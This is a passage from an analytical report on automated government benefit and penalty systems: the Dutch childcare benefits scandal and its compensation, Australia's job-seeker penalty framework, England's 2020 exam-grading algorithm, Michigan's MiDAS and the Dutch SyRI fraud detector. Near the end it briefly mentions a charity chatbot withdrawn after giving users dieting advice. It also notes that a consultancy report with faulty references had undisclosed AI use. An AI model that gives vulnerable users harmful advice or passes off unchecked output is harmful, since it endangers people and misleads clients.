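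The relevant wording of the Childcare Act had not changed, but the court now concluded that the tax authority could award a benefit for the part of the costs that a parent had paid. It also read section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits as allowing the authority to reduce a recovery. Since the authority now had a choice, it had to weigh the parents' interests and apply the principle of proportionality. The court let the authority decide what to do about people who had already lost their benefit.

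The judges cited the serious financial consequences for parents and reports by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council. Marseille welcomed the result but criticised the court's explanation. He thought the court should have admitted that it had been misreading the Childcare Act, instead of presenting its new reading as a response to social developments. He had more sympathy for its earlier view of section 26, which he also considered strict.

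The state secretaries made their decision before the court ruled, so the court did not end the practice alone. But the ruling removed the objection that had stopped Weekers in 2012, and proportionate payments began two months later.

In 2021 the court reviewed its own conduct. According to Bouwmeester, it acknowledged that it had long failed to give parents the legal protection they could expect from the highest administrative court, and that it had not recognised the systemic failures at the tax authority. Its president said that judges had gone along with the government and parliament for too long and had been too concerned with keeping the case law consistent. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, suggested another reason, which is that Dutch judges generally defer to parliament. This does not fully explain the strict rulings, because parliament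 had never written all-or-nothing recovery into the law.

### The inquiries and the cabinet's resignation

The 2020 committee published its report on 17 December and concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. It listed ten occasions when ministers or senior officials could have decided differently, from the missing hardship clause to Snel's decision to wait for the Donner committee.

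The committee gave several reasons why change took so long. Separate ministries were responsible for policy and for carrying it out, and nobody took charge of the whole problem. Warnings usually concerned one provider, often one suspected of fraud, so ministers did not see how many parents were affected. They also received too little information, and Weekers and Wiebes complained of a "layer of loam" at the tax authority that blocked bad news. The committee accepted none of this as an excuse, because ministers had not asked probing questions or passed the warnings on to their successors. Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

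The second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy across social security and reported in February 2024. Its committee concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. It said the courts had known about the policy's devastating effects and ignored them, a harsher judgement than the Council of State's own. The committee warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

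The committee of the Dutch House of Representatives recommended, among other measures, abolishing the benefits system and moving the highest administrative court out of the Council of State and into the regular judiciary. The move would address the criticism that the court was too close to the government. Making it earlier would not necessarily have changed the court's rulings, since judges in the regular judiciary could have read the law just as strictly.

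### Compensation since 2020

In 2020 the government decided to compensate parents well beyond CAF 11 and expected several thousand victims. More than 68,000 people came forward and 44,000 received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If each received at least the standard €30,000, the payments total more than €1.3 billion. The full cost is higher because parents with greater losses can claim more.

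Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of compensation, told parliament in September 2026 that the government might miss its end-of-2027 target for making an offer to everyone entitled to this additional money. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) explains the delay. Parents can enter their losses on a government website and may have an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose SGH. It needed to complete at least 675 cases a month but was completing about 300. At that rate it would finish about 4,500 by the end of 2027, instead of about 10,000.

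Some families lost custody of their children while they were in financial trouble. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not reassess all these families' files for now, although parents had been promised this. About 300 of the children later gave parliament a letter asking for a review. In December, EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) put the number of children taken from their homes because of the scandal in the thousands and reported that the children still did not know the exact grounds for their removal. Researchers at the University of Groningen had been ready for years to investigate. Until someone does, it will remain unclear how often the debts led to a child's removal.

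### Did the compensation scheme ignore warnings too?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 or more each, the payments to this group would total at least €600 million.

The dispute concerns parents who qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending a letter. The government treated this as bias because these parents had no chance to defend themselves. But the tax authority had kept records of the letters it sent, and officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received one. According to NL Times, the state secretaries responsible knew about the records but blocked their use, and nobody examined the records before dismissing them as incomplete or irrelevant.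 In 2026 government auditors concluded that there was no doubt about the records' accuracy.

The Ministry of Finance did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that nobody could say how many parents had wrongly received money unless every file was reassessed. It said that when the scheme began, people widely assumed the records were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported that the ministry would not reclaim the money, and that ignoring the warnings had delayed help for real victims.

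As in 2017, officials told people with the power to act that something was wrong, and those people did not check. Fear of criticism played a part both times. In 2019 officials worried that pausing debt collection would look like an admission of fault, and NRC's sources said that politicians later feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

However, the compensation scheme erred in the parents' favour because of a policy that the government had chosen openly. Believing parents was reasonable at first, because the tax authority had lost some of their documents and misinformed parliament about their cases. But those failures were reasons to test the letter records on a sample of files rather than leave them unexamined. The later state secretaries also seem to have known more than their predecessors. Officials never told Wiebes or Snel about Palmen's 2017 advice, whereas NRC's sources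 said the later state secretaries knew about the records and prevented their use.

The figure of 20,000 is less certain than the existence of the warnings, because it comes from insiders' estimates that no inquiry has tested under oath. A letter also rules out only one reason for compensation, so a parent who received one could still have lost a whole year's benefit over a missing signature.

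## Australia's automated job-seeker penalties after Robodebt

While the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt, another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was unlawfully cancelling the benefits of unemployed Australians. The framework penalises people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Government lawyers questioned some of its cancellations in September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission reported, and the department in charge paused them almost ten months later. That was a faster response than in Robodebt, which continued for nearly three years after the press explained its main fault. But the same department took more than three years to fix a software error it had found in 2020.

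### How the penalties work

Many people on unemployment benefits must complete "mutual obligations", such as applying for a minimum number of jobs each week. For most of them, a provider, which is an outside organisation under government contract, sets the tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the main computer system. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, pays the benefits and can reduce or cancel them.

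The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the three zones of the framework, which began in July 2018. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of doing the tasks, they enter the Penalty Zone.

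In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the benefit and must wait four weeks, then apply again. In 2025 the standard benefit started at A$715 a fortnight, so the four-week wait meant losing at least A$1,430. People leave the Penalty Zone after three months without a failure.

Suspension, a separate measure, stops the payment until the person gets back in touch. The person then normally receives the missed money. In the Penalty Zone, the computer suspends payments automatically, before anyone at Services Australia has investigated whether the person had an excuse. A suspended person who does not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks of being notified can lose the benefit entirely.

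People therefore make several of the decisions. Providers judge whether there was a valid reason for a missed task. Services Australia judges whether someone is capable of the tasks and, in the Penalty Zone, whether they had an excuse. These decisions were not always reliable. Some providers entered appointments in the system after their scheduled time, then recorded that the person had not attended. In one example from documents released as DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a 10 am appointment was booked at 3 pm the same day. Checks by the department reduced such incorrect entries from about 1,248 a month in August 2023 to about 456 in July 2025.

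### How staff came to ignore a change in the law

Until 8 April 2022, the law required Services Australia to impose the penalty if someone in the Penalty Zone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to decide whether cancelling the benefit was an appropriate response. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

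The computer system did not change. When an official decided that a person had no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the system immediately cancelled the benefit, leaving the official no opportunity to consider the second question. Officials did not raise it on their own initiative either. Robodebt had removed the human investigation that used to come before a debt, whereas here an official examined each case but left out part of the decision that the law required.

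Services Australia could have noticed the problem before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 it asked DEWR what replacing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice and that it expected no changes to processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia pursued the matter further.

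DEWR's policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said the amendment had never been designed to support automated decisions. Responsibility was diffuse because the policy team knew about the computer system, the lawyers knew about the law, and neither group checked with the other.

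Routine quality checks did not find the fault either. DEWR tested whether the software followed the business rules that policy staff had set for it, but could not show the Ombudsman that it had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia looked for individual decisions that the law did not support, but it assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they would not have stood out.

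### When the department learned of each fault

The table combines the legal fault with five software errors that the Ombudsman listed.

| Fault | DEWR learned of it | Repaired or paused | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, from July 2018 | April 2020 | August to September 2023 | 1,165, including the next error |
| A second error had the same effect after policy changes in December 2020 | June 2021 | August to September 2023 | Included above |
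| Repairs to the first two errors stopped some people leaving the Penalty Zone after DEWR had removed a demerit | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
| Software moved people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete, from July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| Software counted the four weeks for reconnecting from the wrong date, which cost people two days | Late September 2024 | Cancellations of this type paused on 24 September 2024 | DEWR was still investigating in November 2024 |
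| Cancellations without the discretion required from April 2022 | September 2023 | 4 July 2024 | 964 |

The first error has the longest delay in the table. DEWR's computer staff found it in April 2020, five months after the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. The department's assurance staff uncovered the resulting penalties only in July 2023, and the repairs followed within about two months. The computer staff may not have reported that people had lost money because of the error. If so, the delay came more from poor communication inside the department than from a decision to tolerate the penalties.

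According to papers released by DEWR, the minister's office received a brief about the Penalty Zone on 8 September 2023, with a response requested within a week to reduce the risk of further inappropriate penalties. Three days later, at a meeting about a related matter, the Australian Government Solicitor raised the legal problem with the cancellations.

These errors were only part of the total. *Another big little Targeted Compliance Framework crisis*, an article on the social policy blog Power to Persuade, counted 55 defects in departmental records and nearly 1,800 incorrect penalties from three major errors.

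### Ten months from the first warning to the pause

Unlike DHS in 2017, DEWR sent its request for outside legal advice. It did so on 20 October 2023, almost six weeks after the government lawyers had raised the problem, and asked for an answer by 3 November. The lawyers it consulted needed more information about how the two agencies' systems worked together. They postponed their advice several times and delivered a draft on 25 March 2024.

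DEWR did not pause the cancellations then. It sent the lawyers comments on their March draft and further material, and in late May they said they needed to reconsider the draft as a result. On 1 July the lawyers told the Secretary, Natalie James, their likely conclusions. On 3 July they put these conclusions in writing and withdrew the draft. DEWR paused the cancellations the next day. The final advice arrived in September.

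The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the penalties in September 2023, but concluded that the March draft gave it enough certainty to act. He wrote that by continuing, the department appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers. James replied that she had not had advice based on all the relevant facts until July. Her chronology partly supports this, since the lawyers described the March draft as provisional. But the uncertainty was a reason to pause early, because DEWR could easily have reversed a temporary pause, whereas a person who lost four weeks' income might be unable to pay rent.

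The final advice came six months after the first draft, rather than the three months the Royal Commission had recommended, but DEWR kept pursuing the question and acted before the lawyers had finished. The contrast with DHS suggests that officials had become more willing to hear that a system might be unlawful, although the sources do not prove that Robodebt caused the change.

DEWR was less open with people outside government. It made no announcement in July 2024 and did not tell the Ombudsman about the problem until 27 November. The next day, it mentioned the problem in a note accompanying some statistics. The chronology of its dealings with the lawyers does not record any briefing of the minister. On 29 November, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister, Murray Watt (*Immediate Action in response to potential illegality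 of Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2024).

ACOSS's *Government not confident in legality of income support system* (2025) reports that neither Watt nor James could say at a Senate hearing in February 2025 that they were confident the framework was operating legally. ACOSS also said that ten people had died after their payments were illegally cancelled, and asked the government to explain the circumstances. The timing alone does not show that the cancellations caused the deaths.

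James later paused other penalties as reviews found more problems. By March 2025 she had stopped all payment cancellations and reductions for missed obligations, though most suspensions continued throughout. ACOSS reported that the failures announced that month affected more than 10,000 people.

### What the reviews found

In December 2024, DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine its computer system. Deloitte reported in June 2025 that it could not give an assurance that the framework worked reliably or in line with the law and policy. Deloitte could fully match only 23% of the business rules to legislation. Programmers had patched the software so often that it had become unstable, and Deloitte considered further failures inevitable without reform.

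One of its urgent recommendations was to stop DEWR's system from sending cancellation instructions to Services Australia. The Secretary had paused cancellations for failing to reconnect in September 2024, but 45 people still lost their payments automatically on those grounds between October and December.

Deloitte nevertheless thought that suspending the whole framework was unjustified, because the system produced relatively few errors while handling more than 640,000 cases a month. This argument depends on whether errors could be detected. If most of the rules had no complete link to the law, a low count of known errors is weak evidence of how many decisions were unlawful. Deloitte was also not asked to judge the system's legality.

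In August 2025 a journalist's question about the report's academic references led DEWR to ask Deloitte for a full check. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on disclosing AI use to clients, and DEWR asked it to refund A$97,587 of its A$439,142 fee. The faulty references cast doubt on the report's comparisons with academic research. They matter less for its criticism of the software, because DEWR accepted that neither the 2018 design nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and computer rules. DEWR's separate legal review also tended to support that criticism.

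The Ombudsman's first report, published on 6 August 2025, found that both agencies had acted contrary to law. It was much firmer than his office's 2017 report on Robodebt, which left out the conclusion of the office's own lawyers that averaging had no legal basis. He recommended that DEWR not resume the cancellations for persistent failures until it had corrected the errors and could ensure that decisions complied with the law. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations.

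The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), examined how DEWR had treated the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of people using the employment services. Nearly a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

By 1 December 2025 the agencies had repaid A$872,964 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of the basic benefit and would do little for someone who had also lost their home. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because people who wanted more had to search for old records to prove losses that the government had caused. He recommended that DEWR consider all the harm and help people provide information before it decided on compensation.

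He also found that DEWR and Services Australia overturned many of the providers' decisions, but that DEWR's action against providers did not seem to match the scale of the problem. Automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone made it harder for people to challenge a penalty. He asked the agencies to review these suspensions, and ideally to give people five days to explain or reconnect before stopping their payments.

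### Why the penalties resumed in October 2026

On 4 August 2026 the new Secretary of DEWR, Simon Duggan, announced that two of the paused measures would return on 26 October: cancellations for not reconnecting within four weeks, and suspensions for refusing suitable work or failing to start a job. The table shows what happened to the cancellations and reductions.

| Penalty | Paused | Position in late October 2026 |
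|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Paused, expected to resume in early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Paused, expected to resume in early 2027 |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Paused, expected to resume in early 2027 |

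The department's main reason, Duggan explained in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, was its responsibility to administer the law as parliament had enacted it. He made the return conditional on testing, software changes and better guidance for decision-makers. The other penalties needed more time because the government had promised human involvement in important decisions, and discretion where the law required it. AAP reported that he told a Senate committee this meant larger changes to computer systems and staff training.

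The Ombudsman's recommendation against resuming cancellations covered only those for persistent failures, so DEWR did not go against it. But cancellations for not reconnecting are far more common, with more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement by five members of DEWR's advisory group. By comparison, there were 985 unlawful cancellations for persistent failures in 27 months.

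The five organisations objected that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. They also said people routinely waited more than three hours on the department's helpline about unfair penalties. If that is right, some people could lose a payment for failing to reconnect while they were trying to get through.

Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres and was one of the five, estimates that the framework has illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about the reconnection cancellations but did not rule on them. The estimate is still an advocacy group's legal analysis, but it shows how many people could be affected by a question that the two reports left open.

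Duggan's argument from the law is persuasive only if the repaired process is lawful, since an unlawful process would not carry out parliament's wishes. The public has little means of checking whether it is lawful. As the penalties returned, the Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) said that the current minister, Amanda Rishworth, had refused to say she was confident the system was lawful. It also said the returning rules allowed cancellations without human oversight.

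The Australian Unemployed Workers' Union responded with protests, according to Wardley's *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (2026). The Antipoverty Centre published a guide to help people challenge what their providers told them, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). In the same month, DEWR was due to begin inviting people to claim compensation for incorrect cancellations. People can also claim for non-financial losses, which partly addresses the Ombudsman's criticism of the first payments.

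### Attempts to regulate automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and let independent experts examine the business rules. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

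Both ideas apply to the faults in the Targeted Compliance Framework. An expert who could compare the published rules with the 2022 law might have noticed that the computer still treated "may" as "must". An auditor could have checked the rules against the legislation years before Deloitte did. Neither would necessarily have shortened the ten months DEWR took to act after it learned of the problem, unless the auditor could also order a pause.

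The 2022 law that introduced the discretion also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework for employment services, with rules on fairness, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias. Stuart Robert, who had been responsible for Robodebt in its final months, promised the framework as minister. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, but put it aside after the Royal Commission reported so that the framework would be consistent with the government's wider plans for automated decisions.

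The response to Robodebt therefore delayed a protection that parliament had already ordered. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have adopted the rules and revised them later. The department consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 but was still considering the responses when the penalties resumed in October.

The wider plans also progressed slowly. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government moved to regulate automated decisions under the Attorney-General's leadership (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). A private member's bill, which comes from an MP who is not a minister, followed in September. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

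Objections to automated systems can now reach parliament quickly, as they did in the 2026 dispute over automated aged care assessments. Complaints about Robodebt also reached parliament early, but they did not stop the scheme.

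## Automated systems that were withdrawn sooner

Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries both lasted a long time, so studying them alone cannot show why harmful systems last. If responsibility were divided between several bodies in 60% of faulty government systems, and this had no effect on how long the systems ran, about 60% of the long-running scandals would still involve divided responsibility. Anyone who studied only those scandals could mistake it for the cause. Comparing them with systems that were withdrawn sooner provides a partial check against this error.

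England's exam regulator dropped its grading algorithm four days after publishing the first results. The US state of Michigan stopped making automated accusations of unemployment fraud after 22 months. In the Netherlands, a court ruling ended SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after more than five years. SyRI lasted longer than Robodebt, but only about half as long as the all-or-nothing recovery of Dutch childcare benefits.

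### England's exam grades in August 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. These exams included A-levels, which pupils take at about 18 and which largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject.

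The teachers' grades were generous, and more so at some schools than at others. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual therefore built a model that predicted how many pupils at each school would get each grade in a subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well the new pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils then received the predicted grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

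Suppose the model predicted two As, six Bs and twelve Cs for a class of 20, and the teachers had given five As. The pupils ranked third, fourth and fifth would get Bs, however good their own work was. In groups of fewer than 15, the model put more weight on the teachers' grades, because no statistical method could reliably predict results for so few pupils.

When pupils got their A-level results on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Overall, grades were still slightly higher than in 2019. Ofqual had tested the model on that year's data and found that, in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result. By this measure, giving a B to a pupil who would have earned an A counted as accurate, although the pupil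 could lose a university place as a result.

In *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the problem to the House of Commons Education Committee. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 will miss it in a normal year because their exam goes badly. The algorithm had to pick those 200 without an exam, and the pupils it picked had no chance to prove it wrong.

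The grades also appeared to disadvantage poorer pupils. At grade C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was 10.42% for poorer pupils and 8.34% for richer pupils. Private schools benefited from the rule on small groups. Taylor replied that the model had reduced private schools' advantage compared with unadjusted teachers' grades, and Ofqual's analysis found that differences between social groups had changed little from earlier years. Both sides could be right, since one compared the results with teachers' grades and the other with past exams.

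Ministers heard about the risks well before results day, but as in Australia and the Netherlands, early warnings did not stop the system from being used. On 16 March Ofqual advised that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for all pupils would be "challenging, if not impossible". A paper of 1 May warned ministers of widespread dissatisfaction, and a briefing for the prime minister's office on 7 August covered strong pupils at schools with weak past results. Ofqual estimated that about 0.2% of grades were potentially anomalous and planned to correct them on appeal. The day before the results, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) still called its approach the fairest available.

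The public reaction to the results led Ofqual to abandon the algorithm. Scotland had already given up its algorithm, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had responded by promising English pupils that they could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson objected that evening, and Ofqual's board withdrew the rules at a meeting at about 10 pm. By then, Taylor told the MPs, the situation was "rapidly getting out of control". On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades, and the government announced the change on Monday 17 August. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher could keep it, according to Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020* (2020).

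In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) conceded that there was more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Taylor went further and argued that even a better algorithm would have been unacceptable, because the available information could not predict individual results well enough. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) gives his argument some support, since England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and all four lost public confidence. The Office also criticised the exam regulators for checking few individual results by hand before publication and for not fully explaining the models' limits.

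Ofqual could reverse course quickly because the exam boards already had the teachers' grades. But the change let through the inflated grades that the algorithm was meant to prevent, and David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, was receiving far more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud. The system looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. Steve Gray, a lawyer for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that it could then issue a finding of fraud without any human involvement, which he called "robo-fraud". In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average.

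The penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repaying the benefit. Someone accused of wrongly receiving US$1,000 faced a bill of US$5,000 plus interest. The state collected these debts by taking money from people's wages and tax refunds. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that lawsuits also accused the system of making crude assumptions, such as accepting an employer's word that a worker had resigned, which would rule out benefits, when the worker had been laid off.

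Unemployment appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit covered in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Gray's warning was broadcast on 24 July. In early August the agency ended fully automated findings and required trained staff to decide every case.

The agency later reviewed its old findings after federal officials and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, raised concerns. The table shows the results for three sets of cases.

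| Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 20,965 of 22,427 | 93% |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement (reviewed by May 2017) | 6,872 of 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Penalty cases that nobody had appealed (completed review, August 2017) | About 44,000 of 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts in the first row. The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from these counts and applies only to the fully automated cases. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total in the last row, which probably overlaps with the other two. Findings that involved staff had a lower error rate, but nearly half were still reversed.

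Many of the errors in the second row resembled Robodebt's. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter in 72% of the reversals, or about 4,900 cases. This made claimants who had worked for only part of the quarter look as if they had lied about being out of work. After the US Department of Labor disallowed this method, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which many employers were slow to do. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not prove its case, and some of these people may still have been overpaid. Michigan published this explanation in May 2017, while the Australian government was still defending averaging.

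Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ended only its fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It kept MiDAS and had staff verify the system's findings, Government Technology reported. In a court settlement, the agency also agreed to keep delaying collection during appeals and to match wages to particular weeks, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

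People already accused waited much longer for relief. In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and in August it announced US$20.8 million in refunds, according to WKAR (2017). The refunds did not cover other losses. A class action over compensation, *Bauserman*, began in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year. Bridge Michigan quoted a lawyer who was still getting daily calls about similar problems with MiDAS long after the state had required human review.

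### SyRI, the secret Dutch fraud detector

From 2014, Dutch law allowed municipalities and national agencies to combine their records through SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) to find people likely to be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. SyRI was separate from the tax authority's risk classification model. The rules covered 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education, debts and benefits. The Council of State, acting as adviser on legislation, had warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the list did not cover.

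The Ministry of Social Affairs ran the analysis on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. SyRI produced reports on people who might deserve investigation, and the participating bodies could then investigate them. It did not itself stop anyone's benefit. The government did not tell residents that it had analysed their data or flagged them. It also kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

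Dutch civil rights organisations took the state to court over SyRI in 2018, a case that Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues discuss in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but the system was so closed that nobody could check whether the intrusion into people's lives was justified. The government did not appeal.

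Secrecy had protected SyRI from complaints, because people could not contest a report they did not know about. In court, that secrecy became the main weakness in the state's case. The organisations did not have to find a falsely accused resident or prove an error rate.

### How the three endings compare

The table compares the three systems. For the exam grades, the second row measures time from results day, when the harm became visible. For MiDAS, it measures time from the end of 2014, after a year in which fraud findings multiplied. For SyRI, it measures time from the start of the lawsuit.

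| | Exam grades | MiDAS | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use to withdrawal | 4 days | 22 months, for fully automated findings | Between 5 and 6 years |
| First strong evidence to withdrawal | 4 days | About 8 months | About 2 years |
| Did harm fall on everyone at once? | Yes | No | No |
| Could victims recognise a common cause? | Yes, immediately | Only by comparing cases | Hardly, because nobody told them |
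| Did they have political weight? | Yes | Little | Little, but organisations sued on behalf of the public |
| Did money depend on the system? | No | Yes, through repayments and penalties | Finding fraud could save money |
| Could a court rule on the whole system? | The government gave way first | A lawsuit challenged the practice but ended in a settlement | Yes |

How long each withdrawal took depends on the starting point. The exam case took five months instead of four days if counted from Ofqual's first advice to ministers. For MiDAS, the delay after Gray's broadcast was only about two weeks. SyRI continued for more than five years after the Council of State raised a serious objection in its advice.

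The timing of the harm helps explain why the grading algorithm in England was withdrawn so quickly. Pupils across the country received their results on the same morning, with university places at stake that week. They knew that an algorithm had changed the grades, and their teachers could often tell them which grades they had recommended. Robodebt recipients got their letters over several years, and DHS could treat each complaint as a dispute about one person's records. But they too had traced their complaints to a common cause by January 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended, so recognising the fault was not enough to get a system withdrawn quickly.

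Pupils also had parents and teachers in every constituency, and nobody suspected the pupils of cheating the state. Robodebt affected more than 400,000 people, so the number of people affected does not alone explain why it lasted longer. Many politicians and officials had assumed from the start that benefit recipients might owe money.

No budget depended on the exam algorithm. MiDAS did bring in money, and a lawyer for the claimants told The Guardian that Michigan was "balancing the books" at the expense of its poorest residents. Financial pressure may make a system harder to end, but Michigan stopped the automatic findings while the fourfold penalties were still law.

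Michigan's MiDAS is the closest match to Robodebt. Both systems looked for mismatches in income records, used averaged wages as evidence and targeted people who had little influence. But Michigan ran its unemployment programme under federal supervision, and the Department of Labor could disallow averaging, whereas the Australian Ombudsman could only make recommendations. It is unclear whether the department's decision to disallow averaging came before Michigan stopped the automatic findings, so the decision may have mattered more for the later reversals.

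SyRI's opponents could challenge the legislation itself. The Australian government avoided a ruling in Madeleine Masterton's case by cancelling her debt, but the Dutch state had no individual debt to cancel in the SyRI case. The Council of State, however, heard the childcare parents' cases one by one and for years upheld the strict rule in each.

### Research on abandoned algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* looks for patterns across 40 automated systems. Johnson and colleagues gathered cases from academic papers, AI incident databases, web searches and conversations with experts, then selected those that had enough public documentation and covered a range of uses. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in one place, and were still using the other 16. The sample includes SyRI and the exam grading system but not MiDAS or Robodebt.

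The researchers built a timeline for each case from news reports, court papers and other public documents, then looked for recurring kinds of events. They identified six phases:

- **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists or does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics test its results or investigate how it was designed.
- **Dissemination:** they publicise what they have found.
- **Dialogue:** the owner answers them, in public or in court.
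- **Decision:** the owner or an authority keeps, repairs or ends the system.
- **Death:** the owner replaces the system and may deal with past harm.

These phases can repeat or occur in a different order, and some cases skip one or more. The 2017 repairs to Robodebt would count as a decision to keep the system, after which the critics had to continue their campaign.

Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop them, sometimes very quickly. An American eating-disorder charity withdrew a chatbot two days after a user's warning about its dieting advice spread online. Oregon's child welfare department had used a risk-screening tool for four years, but dropped it about two weeks after a critical news story. The systems that courts or regulators shut down all took much longer to end, often years. Litigation itself may not be the cause of the delay, because critics are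 more likely to sue when the owner has already refused to listen, so the cases that reach court involve the most stubborn owners.

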